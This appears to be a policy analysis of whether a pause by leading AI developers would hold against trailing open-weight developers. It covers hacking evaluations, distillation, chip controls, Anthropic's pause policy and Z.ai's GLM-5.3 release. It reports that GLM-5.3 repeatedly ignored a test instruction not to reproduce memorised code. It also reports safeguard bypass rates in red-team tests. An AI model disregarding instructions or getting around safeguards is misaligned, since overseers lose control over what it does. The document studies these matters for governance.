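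Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model overall, does not seem to have had an official hacking test yet. Its short lag behind the frontier in general ability is a poor guide to its hacking ability, because Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than in general ability.

### How a test can miss a capability

The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, less than the older GLM-5.2. The logs showed that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the model's reasoning carried over from one step to the next, and the score rose to 8.34. The institute could not say which of the three changes had raised the score.

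An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have reported that open models were falling behind. The institute had said on 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, that the spread of advanced exploit-writing to open models was limited so far, but Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3. A commitment that binds trailing developers only after official tests find a dangerous ability would have taken effect late in this case.

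Tests can also overstate a model's ability when it remembers relevant code from training. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered, sometimes only to confirm what it had already found. Closed models do this too. ExploitBench has the same weakness because it uses known flaws, and a model trained later may have read more about them. GLM-5.3's score may therefore overstate how well it can attack unfamiliar software.

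Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. This was a minor failure to follow an instruction in a test, but it is somewhat relevant to loss of control because anyone can run GLM-5.3 as an agent without supervision from Z.ai.

### Biology

There is no comparable estimate of how far trailing models lag in biology. The closest is SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. AISI says its results don't support conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

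CAISI's biology tests mostly measured willingness to answer. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. But CAISI graded only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions could look as dangerous as one that gave good ones.

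GLM-5.2 does nearly as well as the leaders' models on general science tests. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, CAISI recorded 91% for GLM-5.2, 91% for Opus 4.8 and 96% for GPT-5.5. On harder problems from science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, while the three American models scored between 79% and 83%. These tests cover textbook science and don't measure how well a model could guide a novice through laboratory work, where many of the difficulties are practical.

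A model's hacking ability is much easier to test than its ability to help people do dangerous biology, because a computer can run an exploit and record within minutes whether it worked. To test the biological ability, researchers have to watch novices attempt safe versions of the work in a laboratory, with and without the model. These trials are slow and expensive, and a trailing developer may release a new model before one is finished.

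The missing estimate matters because several leading developers could not rule out in 2025 that their models would help novices make weapons, and GLM-5.2 has the general ability of a leading model from the end of that year. It may well have reached the level that worried those developers, but general ability does not reliably predict a specific skill, as the hacking results show. A government that relies on a leaders-only commitment to limit biological misuse therefore does not know how long it has before trailing models can give novices this help, or whether they already can.

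### Whether open models help defenders more

Hugging Face sees a follower's open release as a help to defenders, whereas this section has so far treated it as a loss. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. The Decoder also says open-weight models played a part in the defence, but adds that fending off the attack took real effort.

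Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than their victims. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

There are examples of open models helping both defenders and attackers. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Axios reports that the security company Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The Japanese institute cites reports of criminals running open-weight models on hijacked cloud accounts. Nobody has counted the attacks that open models have caused and prevented, so these examples don't show which effect is larger.

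Some defenders could get the same help from a closed model as from an open one. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of the model found 271 flaws that the Firefox team fixed in a single release. The team's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. These defenders had a head start because attackers did not yet have the model, and an immediate open release would have removed that advantage.

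Open models are more valuable to defenders who are outside such programmes or cannot send confidential data to another company. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open models, and the assurance that no provider can change or withdraw them. Leading developers could meet part of this need by vetting more defenders, which would weaken the case for openly releasing the most dangerous abilities. But they could not easily vet every hospital and small software project in the world.

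Attackers can also get at some of the abilities that closed models are meant to block. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies can repair those weaknesses. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic chose the techniques and was judging its own product, so the exact difference needs outside confirmation.

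An experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October supports Papadatos's point about speed. Open-source projects often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads the fix can learn about the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. So even when defenders find a flaw first, their fix can help an attacker who has a good enough model. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shipping each fix as soon as it publishes the code, but users would still have to install it.

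## Why followers catch up, and how much they depend on the leaders

If the leaders stopped, followers might continue at the same speed, slow down at once, or stall after reaching the level where the leaders stopped. Their speed up to that level matters mainly for misuse, and their speed beyond it for loss of control.

Whether restraint commitments must bind followers depends on why followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways that companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up for the gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Only invention can take a follower past the frontier, although a company that gets close by copying has a better chance of getting ahead later.

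### How the gap has opened and closed

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research company SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide recent AI history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks with tools. They tested each era's main models on benchmarks from that era. In each era, a leading laboratory jumped ahead with a new kind of model, and other developers then worked out what it had done and closed the gap.

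OpenAI began the reasoning era with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it 8.5 months later. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era.

The result rests on only three eras and depends on which model the timing starts from. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Six months is closer to 70% of the earlier time than to half. The measure also counts only the time taken to match an early model of each era. The leaders have newer models by then, so followers could copy faster and still be just as far behind.

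The end of the early scaling era is the closest thing on record to a pause by the leaders. OpenAI spent that time making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, and the best released models barely improved. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129, while GPT-5 scored 150 nine months later. Followers kept advancing during this period, and in December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.5 points of GPT-4o on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues use.

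Followers kept advancing until they reached a nearly static frontier. Nobody knows whether they would have passed it, because OpenAI had released o1-preview three months earlier. Progress had not paused much in private either, since every major laboratory was already working on reasoning.

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes a steadier gap. In February, Lambert, who builds open models at Ai2, estimated the gap at about six months and thought it would most likely be six to nine months in future. Many people had expected the leaders' far greater resources to widen it. Lambert suggests it has stayed the same because each further improvement takes disproportionately more computing power.

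A steady gap means that followers have been advancing as fast as the leaders, but their pace may depend on the leaders' progress.

### Published methods and departing staff

A pause cannot take back what the leaders have published or what their former employees remember. Followers can often reconstruct a method from very little information. When Google DeepMind presented its protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Epoch AI notes that within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, possibly using half the computing power, that scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

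Even so, copying saves a follower less work than one might expect. A company that learned a leader's method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently have a lot to work out for themselves. The leaders also copy the followers, which is easy when the followers publish their models.

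Followers would gradually run out of new methods to copy if the leaders stopped all capabilities research. If the leaders stopped only their largest training runs, their researchers could keep finding and publishing methods that an unbound follower could use. A pause might also lead more researchers to join companies that were still building, because they disagreed with the pause or had less to do. Pay currently discourages such moves, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. There is no evidence yet on what they would do in a long pause.

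Followers also learn from one another, and a pause in America would not stop this exchange. Lambert says that Chinese laboratories deliberately build on each other's published work, while Silicon Valley researchers swap secrets with friends. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, also credits this openness with keeping Chinese developers close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone.

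### Knowing that something is possible

Followers also save effort because the leaders have shown them what works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after one runner had done it. OpenAI's o1 showed that a language model could learn to reason at length, and within months several laboratories had built their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less computing power.

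A leader that keeps a model to itself but announces what it can do still gives followers this information. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and the restriction did not stop Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from roughly matching the model's exploit-writing within five months. Z.ai did have a comparable model it could learn from, because OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 in the same month as Anthropic's announcement.

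If the leaders paused, followers would still know that everything the leaders had already achieved was possible. To go further, they would have to choose among many untested ideas, with less computing power than the leaders have for trying ideas that might fail.

### Distillation

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The leaders forbid competitors to do this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

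MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls DeepSeek's share negligible and estimates that the other two companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Ai2 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data for its Olmo 3 model, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. MiniMax and Moonshot therefore obtained enough data to improve a model, but Lambert doubts that the data was crucial or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

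Some experiments suggest how far distillation can make up for having less computing power. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with 97% for R1. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, where it scored 62% and R1 scored 72%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34% on the science questions. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only part of its training. From results like these, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power "several times" smaller but does not remove it.

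The main argument that followers could manage without distillation is that in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by solving problems, the model has to practise on its own attempts, so a leader's answers can't take their place (Beren, 2026, *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*). Distilled examples mostly help at the start, when a model would otherwise solve too few problems to learn from. A developer can replace them by having its model try each problem many times and training it on the successes, which takes more computing power. It can also pay experts to write examples, as American companies do. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, which worked but was less efficient.

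Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that distillation matters less than it used to. It is most useful when a developer moves into an unfamiliar subject, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and developers of open models have sometimes gained more from distilling a smaller one. If so, followers could keep distilling the leaders' existing models for a good while after a pause began.

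Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that not much would change if leaders delayed or restricted their best models. It describes the permanent loss of distillation as "a temporary setback for some labs". Independent labs would suffer most. Large technology companies such as ByteDance would suffer less because they have plenty of their own data.

The best evidence that followers do depend on the leaders comes from Z.ai, which planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the leaders' improved defences against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Losing access to the leaders' models therefore seems to have slowed at least one strong follower.

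There is no agreed estimate of how much distillation contributes, and most of those offering opinions have a stake in the answer. Beren and Lambert build open models, and Anthropic sells the models that others are copying. The delay at Z.ai is more persuasive than their opinions, but it is known from one anonymous account of one model.

Distillation might shorten a follower's starting gap in the catch-up formula without much affecting its rate of progress. Suppose distillation cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level by a factor of three, while better chips, better methods and higher spending together multiply the follower's effective computing power by ten each year. Without distillation, the follower would need almost six months to make up the factor of three, and would then advance at its old rate. Both numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to others.

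A pause in training would not cause even that loss if the leaders kept selling their existing models. Withdrawing those models would hurt followers more, but followers could still distil each other's models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. A model can also surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. Followers that learned from the leaders' existing models could therefore still surpass those models during a pause.

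### Cheaper training

Epoch AI estimates how many calculations developers used to train some of their models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (open) | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
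| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

GPT-5 took roughly 11 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of its score less than six months later. The computation figure for GPT-5 is little better than a guess, so the true ratio could be quite different. The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 is more reliable. DeepSeek reached the same score three months after Anthropic with about an eighth of the computation. Grok 4 apparently used far more computation than any other model in the table and still scored below Kimi K2.5, so a larger training run does not guarantee a better model.

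The two DeepSeek models are the most useful for estimating a follower's speed. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek gained about four points with almost no increase in training compute. Over the same six months, the best closed models gained about six, from OpenAI's o3 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Better methods and data were therefore enough for DeepSeek to improve at roughly 70% of the leaders' pace. This estimate covers one company over a short period, during which DeepSeek could learn from the leaders. The figures also leave out the compute DeepSeek used for experiments.

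A pause by the leaders would not make training expensive again, because chips would keep improving and followers and universities would keep finding better methods, though the leaders' own contribution might stop. Followers might also find chips easier to get. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has been quadrupling each year. If the leaders bought fewer chips during a pause, others could buy them, though export rules might exclude Chinese companies.

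### The followers' own research

Followers do invent things. DeepSeek devised more efficient methods for handling long texts and for reinforcement learning, and other developers adopted both. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips encourages this, because a company with few chips has good reason to try a risky idea that might greatly reduce the number it needs. A leader with an enormous training run has more to lose if such an idea fails.

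The leaders nevertheless have most of the advantages. They can afford more experiments, and some methods help only at a scale that followers can't reach. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Modern language models, the laws that describe how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. A leader also started each of the three eras that Cloutier and colleagues describe. If progress depends on occasional breakthroughs like these, followers who caught up with leaders who had stopped advancing might spend a long time refining the methods they already had.

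If returns to computing power diminish as steeply as Lambert suggests, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can progress at much more than a tenth of the leader's speed. Followers are also building larger models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) points out that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4 and more than any earlier open-weight model. Still, Lambert thinks an open model would need a fundamental advance, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training, to take the lead permanently.

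### Evidence from chip controls

American export rules have begun to test how much followers depend on computing power. For years Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences when such data centres supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule may show what happens when followers have fewer chips, but it is only a partial test of a leaders' pause, because the leaders are carrying on and followers can still learn from them.

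So far there is little to observe. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late, but The Business Times reported the delay on 26 November, when the rule was a week old, so the rule can hardly explain much of it. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design makes it perform like models three or four times its size.

The larger effects are forecasts. People familiar with Moonshot say the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. This scenario is worse than the present one, because the rule requires licences and does not cut off all access. Moonshot's rate of progress would halve if each release brought the same improvement as before, and would fall by less if each release improved more. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans said the rule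 could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, forecasts the gap in computing power between the US and China. If the US enforces its controls strictly, American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies can use, rather than 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China can make. If the US instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the ratio would fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030. Rhodium expects an outcome between these two scenarios.

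Anthropic has forecast that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could together secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That is several times the lag measured in 2026, and Anthropic would benefit from both measures. Moonshot built Kimi K3 despite earlier controls, but those controls left the overseas route open, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if the US closed that route.

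### How fast followers could go

If the leaders stopped training today, followers would probably keep at least half their present speed, and possibly all of it, until they reached the frozen frontier. They would still have the leaders' published methods, models to distil and the knowledge of what is possible, and training would still be getting cheaper. The flat period after GPT-4 supports the upper end of this range, and DeepSeek's progress on constant training compute suggests about 70% of present speed. Half speed is more likely if governments also restrict chips severely, as Moonshot's forecast implies. With a four-month gap, followers would catch up in four to eight months, or somewhat later if the leaders blocked distillation.

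There is much less evidence about what followers would do next. They seem unlikely to stall completely, since they have good researchers and already produce methods that the leaders copy. They also seem unlikely to match the leaders' old pace while they have a fraction of the leaders' computing power and no record of starting a new era in AI. A reasonable guess is 25% to 70% of that pace, but a single breakthrough by a follower could make that estimate far too low.

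A leaders-only pause is therefore likely to delay new dangers of losing control by more than it delays misuse of abilities the leaders have already demonstrated. If the first serious danger of losing control were six months of progress beyond the frozen frontier, followers would need roughly nine months to two years to reach it after catching up, or less if they could use the paused leaders' idle chips.

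## What companies and governments have done when rivals were not bound

No leading developer has stopped training for long enough to show how quickly followers would catch up, so the evidence so far comes from smaller decisions. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, partly because other developers had not made one. It also withheld a powerful hacking model from the public, and four months later a Chinese follower briefly held back the weights of a model with some of the same abilities. Policy changes can show what a company expects its rivals to do, but withheld models are better evidence of how long restraint lasts, and there are very few examples of them.

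### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards in place. Most readers thought the commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

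Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception for rivals, which Williams and Freund trace through the early versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

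Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. It added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

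In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The policy change is therefore evidence of what a leading developer fears, but it does not show that a trailing developer has ever made a pause fail.

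The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, for instance, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Security strong enough to stop most state hackers from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation. A promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which depend on competitors:

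| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
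| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. These promises therefore mostly concern loss of control and the speed of AI research.

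The table has no row for a careless competitor close behind. In that case Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy does not require it. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, it must publish a comparison with those developers and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

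These clauses could soon matter. METR's October estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, which is close to the second definition of a highly capable model. But the estimate is imprecise, and Anthropic's test is stricter than a simple doubling because it compares the new pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research.

### Whether Anthropic should have kept the promise

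Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that its biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely for now. Part of the defence is that the old policy put Anthropic's staff under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because the company might have to stop if it had. A company has less reason to play down a danger that it only has to describe.

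A pause might also fail to persuade anyone. Suppose Anthropic paused because it could no longer show that its models were safe, but could not show that they were dangerous either. Politicians might well dismiss this as a false alarm, while other developers recruited its staff and raised money from its investors. On this view, a company should pause when the evidence and the politics are right, rather than promise in advance to pause at a particular threshold.

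Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but later partly accepted it. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because it is more honest than keeping a promise that the company would not follow in practice. They also think using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even if that was false. But they still see a real loss, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have meant visibly breaking a promise and facing scrutiny for it. They expect a report that admits a high risk and then defends the release to attract less attention. Other companies may also weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

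They also point out that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for laws that bind everyone. The company could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for safety work. A rival's conduct is no reason to avoid such a promise, which costs little and does not require the company to stop.

The safeguards Anthropic did adopt are evidence that one leading developer can sometimes act alone. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, without waiting for other developers. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build the filters these protections required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to write them. Anthropic therefore kept its promise while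 the requirements were manageable, but withdrew the more demanding part before having to carry it out.

### Whether the rivals are leaders or followers

Anthropic refers to "competitors" without distinguishing between leaders and followers. Its test is whether a company has a highly capable model or soon will, and OpenAI and Google are the most likely to meet it. If either had such a model and weak safeguards, Anthropic would be free of both promises to delay, even if every open-weight developer were years behind. Much of the problem Anthropic describes is therefore among the leaders, and an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could deal with it.

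A company slightly behind the frontier has the most to gain from a leader's pause and may treat it as an opportunity to overtake. Anthropic's policy also gives a single follower a great deal of influence, because Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety only if *all* the relevant ones can make a strong case for their safety. If OpenAI and Google could do so but a follower was about to automate its research without such a case, Anthropic would no longer have to delay. It could still choose to, or could sign a separate agreement that required it.

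How much this matters depends on what "soon" means, which Anthropic does not define. Trailing developers have much less computing power for automated research than the leaders, so they could reach Anthropic's threshold considerably later than their benchmark scores suggest.

Unbound developers also make safeguards more expensive. Anthropic recommends that companies protect their weights against the strongest likely thieves who are outside a credible safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. Each capable developer or government that joined would therefore make the others' security a little easier. Yet Anthropic does not want to bind everyone, and would like outside bodies to decide which developers must justify their models' safety and to spare smaller ones unnecessary burden.

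### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's exceptions

The other two leaders have also reserved the right to respond to rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

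Google DeepMind's exception was looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set itself no steps to follow before relaxing them.

OpenAI's exception applied only after a rival had released a model, whereas the second version of Anthropic's policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival was merely getting close. This makes OpenAI's exception harder to abuse. It is also the exception that a follower's open-weight release could most easily trigger, if OpenAI counted the follower as a frontier developer. But even when an open model has no safeguards, a leader's safeguards are still useful, because the leader's model is usually more capable and its filters block help that the open model cannot give.

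### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large partners and more than 40 other organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This is the clearest case of a leader holding back a release while its rivals were free to go ahead. Anthropic wanted defenders to use the adaptation buffer, the time before attackers had a comparable model, to find and repair flaws. It expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to developers with no commitment to using them safely.

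Outsiders expected the buffer to last about as long. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months," according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits after four to five months, so his estimate was slightly optimistic for that skill.

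Finding bugs may not have been the skill to worry about. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks, but that it is uncertain how much better it was at finding them. Tests of bug-finding had become too easy to separate the best models. Companies in the programme did find vastly more flaws than before, though that could partly be because they searched much more.

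OpenAI, another leader, was the first rival to weaken the effect of Anthropic's restraint. In the same month, it began selling GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Anthropic's model on the hardest hacking tasks in official tests. But OpenAI kept control of the model and could filter its answers, and it later required organisations to register before using its strongest hacking models, as Anthropic did. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 weakened the restraint more because anyone who downloads that model can remove its safeguards. A promise that bound OpenAI but not Z.ai would have kept these abilities scarcer in the spring but made little difference by September.

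By 22 May, the defenders were finding flaws faster than they could check them, report them to the software's maintainers, and produce fixes, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Schneier complained that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

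Anthropic had a reason to withhold some details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how much the programme achieved. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how Anthropic later widened access and began to shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them. The company also released Claude Security, which scans software using models already sold to the public, so organisations outside the programme could do some of the same work.

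Judging how well defenders used the buffer would require knowing how many flaws they had repaired by the end of August, when Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. A well-staffed team such as Mozilla's could repair many, but a volunteer who maintains a small program alone might receive dozens of reports and have time for two or three. A month of work by a paid programmer would have helped that volunteer more than another month of restraint by Anthropic or Z.ai.

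### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai showed some restraint even though it had signed no agreement with the leading developers. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Axios reported. It gave selected security partners access in controlled conditions and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a company that works on AI safety in China, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons, according to eWeek.

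The delay applied only to the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists GLM-5.3 as already available through Z.ai's paid services while the weights were still to come. That order is sensible, since Z.ai could still correct mistakes in the hosted model. But Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before the larger model's review was over.

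The two weeks lengthened the buffer that began with Mythos Preview by perhaps a tenth, and the Glasswing partners had already found that repairs take much longer than two weeks. Stronger safeguards were not going to last either, and Z.ai itself acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

Z.ai has since published the weights, and Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads in one month. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed benchmark scores but no findings from the safety review, so outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai would have delayed further if the review had gone badly. Because the delay had a fixed end date and no published standard for release, it may have served more to give defenders time to prepare than to decide whether to publish.

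Even so, the delay is useful evidence that followers will not ignore every danger. Z.ai voluntarily gave up some time in a crowded market. It also had something to gain, since a warning that a model is almost too dangerous to publish is good advertising. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded three days later that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's decision to wait suggests that it took the same danger seriously.

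The way Z.ai built GLM-5.3 makes it harder to design a commitment that covers followers. The model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training. Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find flaws, but its hacking ability still "developed faster than we expected". A limit on large new training runs would probably have missed GLM-5.3, because there was no new base model to count. A rule that relied on developers to predict dangerous abilities might have missed it too. Testing the finished model before publication would have been more likely to work, provided that someone could stop the release.

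### Whom the White House Accord covers

Governments can bind companies that would not restrain themselves, but American restrictions have so far applied mainly to leading developers. In mid-2026, officials restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not stop trailing developers from publishing theirs, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. By August the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models as well, Axios reported.

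On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists six companies that agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

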